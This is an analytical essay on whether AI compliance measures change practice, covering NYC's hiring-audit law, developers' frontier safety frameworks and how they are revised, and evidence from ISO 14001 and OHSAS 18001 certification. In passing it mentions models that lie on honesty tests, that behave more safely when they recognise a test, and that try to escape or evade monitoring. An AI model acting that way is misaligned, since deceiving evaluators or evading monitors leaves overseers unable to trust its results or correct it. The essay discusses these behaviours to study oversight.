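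In decoupling theory, policy and practice should match more closely where customers can easily judge the product. A frontier developer's customers can tell within an hour whether a model writes good code, but not whether it has raised the chance of a catastrophe. If the theory is right, a policy on catastrophic risk is among the company policies most likely to become decoupled from practice.

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) applied a similar idea to auditors. From the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. Power traced the growth to political demands for accountability and control. An auditor who cannot judge directly whether a teacher teaches well can still check whether the school has a system for monitoring teaching. The school then produces records for the auditor, and the public takes comfort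 from what Power called a "ritual of verification", an audit that may reveal little about the lessons.

Power thought audits could fail in two ways. A small office might deal with the auditors while everyone else ignored them, or the demand for records might take over the work, so that teachers, for example, spent their time on documents. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could fail in either way, because the auditor mostly checks whether a company follows its own risk process. But Power also wrote, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), that auditing is not inherently harmful to an organisation's values and may support them.

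### How compliance could do harm

Decoupled compliance sounds like a waste of money rather than a danger. Critics who think it makes people less safe need a longer argument:

1. A company can comply with a standard without making its work much safer.
2. Customers, regulators and the company's own directors often cannot tell when this has happened.
3. They take the certificate or policy as evidence of safety, so they relax other checks.
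4. Those other checks would have prevented more harm than compliance does.

Suppose an AI agent has a 4% chance each year of a serious fault, and the fictional insurer's own tests would catch half of such faults in time, leaving the insurer with a 2% risk. The supplier then obtains a certificate, and the work it does to qualify cuts the chance of a fault to 3%. If the insurer drops its tests because of the certificate, its risk rises to 3%, even though the agent is now less likely to fail. If it keeps testing, its risk falls to 1.5%.

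The argument fails where nobody was checking anyway. A ten-person firm that would never have tested its supplier's model loses nothing by trusting a certificate. Hardly any customers can test for loss of human control, so for catastrophic risk, mostly directors and legislators would relax their checks. For instance, a legislator might decide that developers' published policies make a stricter law unnecessary.

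Wales's risk register and BP's injury figures gave people false comfort, but neither was a certificate. Rules that companies have had time to obey or evade can help show whether compliance itself gives false comfort.

### New York's audits of hiring software

The longest-running example for AI is New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law concerns discrimination, which is far easier to measure than catastrophic risk. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

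For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 employers without audits did not necessarily break the law. Many may have used no automated hiring tool, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. The investigators could not tell employers the law didn't cover from employers that ignored it, because neither group posts anything.

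In nearly all the audits that researchers found, the reported impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have decided that the law did not cover its tool.

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective audit regime. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, so auditors, software vendors and employers worked out for themselves what it meant in practice.

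The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mainly waited for complaints, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached it. The department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

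The department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed no use of AI or posted no audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter that the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. An employer could therefore attract less scrutiny by publishing nothing than by publishing a flawed audit.

The New York case supports the claims that companies can easily satisfy or avoid a rule and that a regulator may not notice. It is much weaker evidence of false assurance, because the Comptroller found that applicants often did not know an AI tool was screening them, and those applicants could not have been reassured by an audit of it.

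Enforcement may improve. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says the new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and takes a more aggressive approach to enforcement in general.

### Whether AI developers keep their promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models and protecting model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%) and Apple lowest (13%). Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

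A zero could mean a company did nothing, or that it kept its security arrangements private, which is often sensible. Some high scores were also misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people identify AI-generated audio and images, but only eight of the 16 made models that produced such material. Wang and colleagues also could not show whether the promises changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models would have scored well on testing without changing anything.

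It is easier to check whether a company has published a safety framework than whether it has followed it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, and eight had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks and found that they are often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept its word.

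Disputes have arisen where frameworks are specific. Gallagher describes several in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

| Company | Its own rule | The disputed release | Its explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Add safeguards against misalignment to a model rated High for cyberattacks | GPT-5.3-Codex, rated High, with measures that OpenAI admitted might appear to fall short | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule was meant only for models that can also work alone for long periods |
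| Google | Run new evaluations after a material increase in performance | An update that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro | The earlier model's evaluations applied, and Google had also run additional ones |
| xAI | Do not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on an honesty test | Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time | The rule did not apply to a model designed for coding |

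When a rule became inconvenient in these cases, each company interpreted it for itself, and no outside body could settle the question before the release. The cases do not show how often companies keep their promises, because they come from a watchdog that looks for violations. xAI's explanation is the least convincing, because a coding agent that lies about its work can do more damage than a chatbot that lies in conversation.

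Under Anthropic's original policy, a model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced a very expensive slowdown. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. If he is right about the pressure, a strict rule can bias the assessment that is supposed to trigger it. Anthropic's later, looser policy may produce more honest assessments, but it also requires less of the company when an assessment finds serious risk.

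The newest study, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), examines how the commitments themselves change. It covers every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traces 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Among existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to a less prominent or non-binding text. For instance, Google DeepMind's definition of one threshold for automated research included an example, a doubling of the earlier pace of progress. The company later removed that figure, while its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

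The 75% figure leaves out the 173 new commitments that developers added, which makes the revisions look worse than they were. If these are included, weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up about 48% of all changes.

Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the developer's own account of the revision. The accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. The test was strict, and an account that named only the general subject of a change counted as a failure. If the writers had just overlooked details, they should have missed both kinds of change about equally often. Zhu thinks the difference fits decoupling better, since organisations tend to advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

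Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, including for Anthropic's own policies, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes independently. The study also covers the wording of policies rather than developers' behaviour. A developer could delete a promise it was already breaking, which would narrow the gap between policy and practice without making anyone safer, or it could weaken a promise and keep the same precautions.

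The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice. The studies support that judgement, but none measures harm, so they cannot show whether developers with better policies have fewer accidents.

### What older management standards did to pollution and injuries

Researchers who study older standards can count harms such as accidents. Their main difficulty is that careful companies may be more eager to get certified. If certified factories have fewer accidents, certification might have made them safer, or safe factories might have found it easier to qualify.

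ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, has the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 42001. Olivier Boiral studied nine certified organisations in Canada for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) and found that compliance was often ceremonial and that daily practice differed from the official system. Case studies like these can show how people use a standard, but not how much the organisations would have polluted without it.

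*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined whether certification itself reduces emissions, using data on more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. The study controlled for each facility's past emissions and record of obeying the law, and modelled the decision to become certified separately from the effect of certification. Certified facilities still reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones.

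Both findings can be true, because organisations can be certified whether they implement a standard thoroughly or superficially. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) compared certified facilities with each other and found that those that had implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental performance. An average benefit across all certified sites is therefore weak evidence of the benefit at any particular site.

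The best evidence on whether compliance improves safety comes from OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard that formed the basis of today's ISO 45001. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined records from some of the world's largest certifiers with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces with fewer injuries and illnesses were more likely to seek certification, and after certification they had 20% fewer cases than similar uncertified workplaces, according to a summary by Bureau Veritas, which sells certification.

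Matching separates the effect of certification from differences that existed beforehand. Suppose, as an invented example, that uncertified factories average six injuries a year per 100 workers and certified ones average four. A simple comparison would suggest that certification cut injuries by a third. But suppose the certified factories already averaged five before they applied. The researchers would compare them with uncertified factories that also started at five. If those stayed at five, certification reduced injuries by 20%, and the rest of the difference was there before certification.

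Matching can account only for differences that researchers can see. A new manager who cared about safety might replace dangerous machines and apply for a certificate in the same year, and any fall in injuries from replacing the machines would then appear to be an effect of the certificate. The injury figures also come from employers' own records, so a change in how staff report injuries could look like a change in safety.

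Evidence from Spain is less encouraging. Among 5,147 firms there, OHSAS 18001 certification was only loosely associated with lower accident rates, and certificates were more common in industries with worse records. Certification could still have helped, because a simple comparison would show no difference if dangerous firms sought certificates and then improved to the average.

These studies count against the view that compliance generally does harm. Some certified organisations changed little, but the large American studies found less pollution and fewer injuries, and none of the studies found that certification made workplaces more dangerous overall.

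### From common injuries to rare catastrophes

Some of the benefit may carry over to catastrophes, because a management system makes someone look for hazards, set deadlines for repairs and investigate near misses. A factory that replaces a leaking valve because an auditor will return next year may prevent both a burn and an explosion. At an AI developer, the same habits could ensure that someone monitors a model during a test and disconnects it from the internet. Those precautions would help against an ordinary security breach and could help against a model trying to escape.

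However, many measures that prevent injuries do nothing to prevent catastrophes, as BP found at Texas City. Effects on catastrophes are also harder to measure. A factory with 40 injuries a year soon finds out whether a new procedure works, but a company that has never had a catastrophe can't tell from another year without one whether its precautions work. Suppose certification cut a plant's yearly chance of an explosion from 1% to 0.8%, also a reduction of 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 35,000 years of operation from certified plants and as many from uncertified ones. No study could measure the effect on the chance of a permanent loss of human control, because the first case would end the study.

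Unlike a factory, an AI model may recognise a test and behave more safely during it, so a company's test results could improve every year while its models became more dangerous.

OHSAS 18001 covers injuries, which is what the researchers measured. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a company to examine loss of control. The habits it encourages may reduce catastrophic risk somewhat, but it would be a mistake to assume that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate reduces that risk by anything like 20%.

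### When compliance changes practice

Outside enforcement makes a measurable difference. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some businesses in high-injury industries to inspect, so researchers could compare inspected and uninspected businesses without the businesses' own attitudes skewing the result. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that injury rates fell by 9.4% at inspected businesses compared with similar uninspected ones. By contrast, employers that ignored New York's hiring law had little reason to expect anyone to notice.

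AI developers now face some legal enforcement in California and the European Union. But Gallagher points out that California's SB 53 provides no independent check that a developer has followed its framework, and that its fines are tiny for such companies. Developers also write their own frameworks, so they can make vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones. Gallagher criticises Anthropic for writing a separate, thinner framework to comply with SB 53 and leaving its more detailed commitments in a document that is not legally binding.

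It also matters who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, changed this at a random selection of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

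In most AI audits, companies still hire their own auditors, as they did under Gujarat's original scheme. This applies both to ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and to audits under the White House accord. Illinois will make audits compulsory, but that alone does not make auditors independent, since Gujarat's original scheme was compulsory too.

Publication requirements are more developed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, lists public disclosure of safety frameworks as a recurring measure in state and international rules, though developers often redact the frameworks. California also requires large developers to send risk assessments to a state office every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's experience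 suggests that publication works badly when a company can decide it has nothing to publish. California's SB 53 is better in this respect because it uses computing power and revenue to determine which developers have the fullest duties.

SB 53 also requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but not to list each one. In the revisions Zhu studied, developers' accounts failed to identify 60% of the changes made before the law took effect and 67% of those made afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, which would take them little work and save outsiders from comparing two long documents line by line.

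AI governance is furthest from having a measurable outcome. Inspectors can count injuries and measure smoke, but nobody can measure how much a developer has reduced the chance of losing control of its models. The nearest substitute is a count of the times models evaded controls or monitoring failed, but a falling count could mean either that the models were behaving better or that the developer was noticing fewer incidents. Outsiders could find out which by staging some violations without warning the developer's monitoring team and checking how many the team reported.
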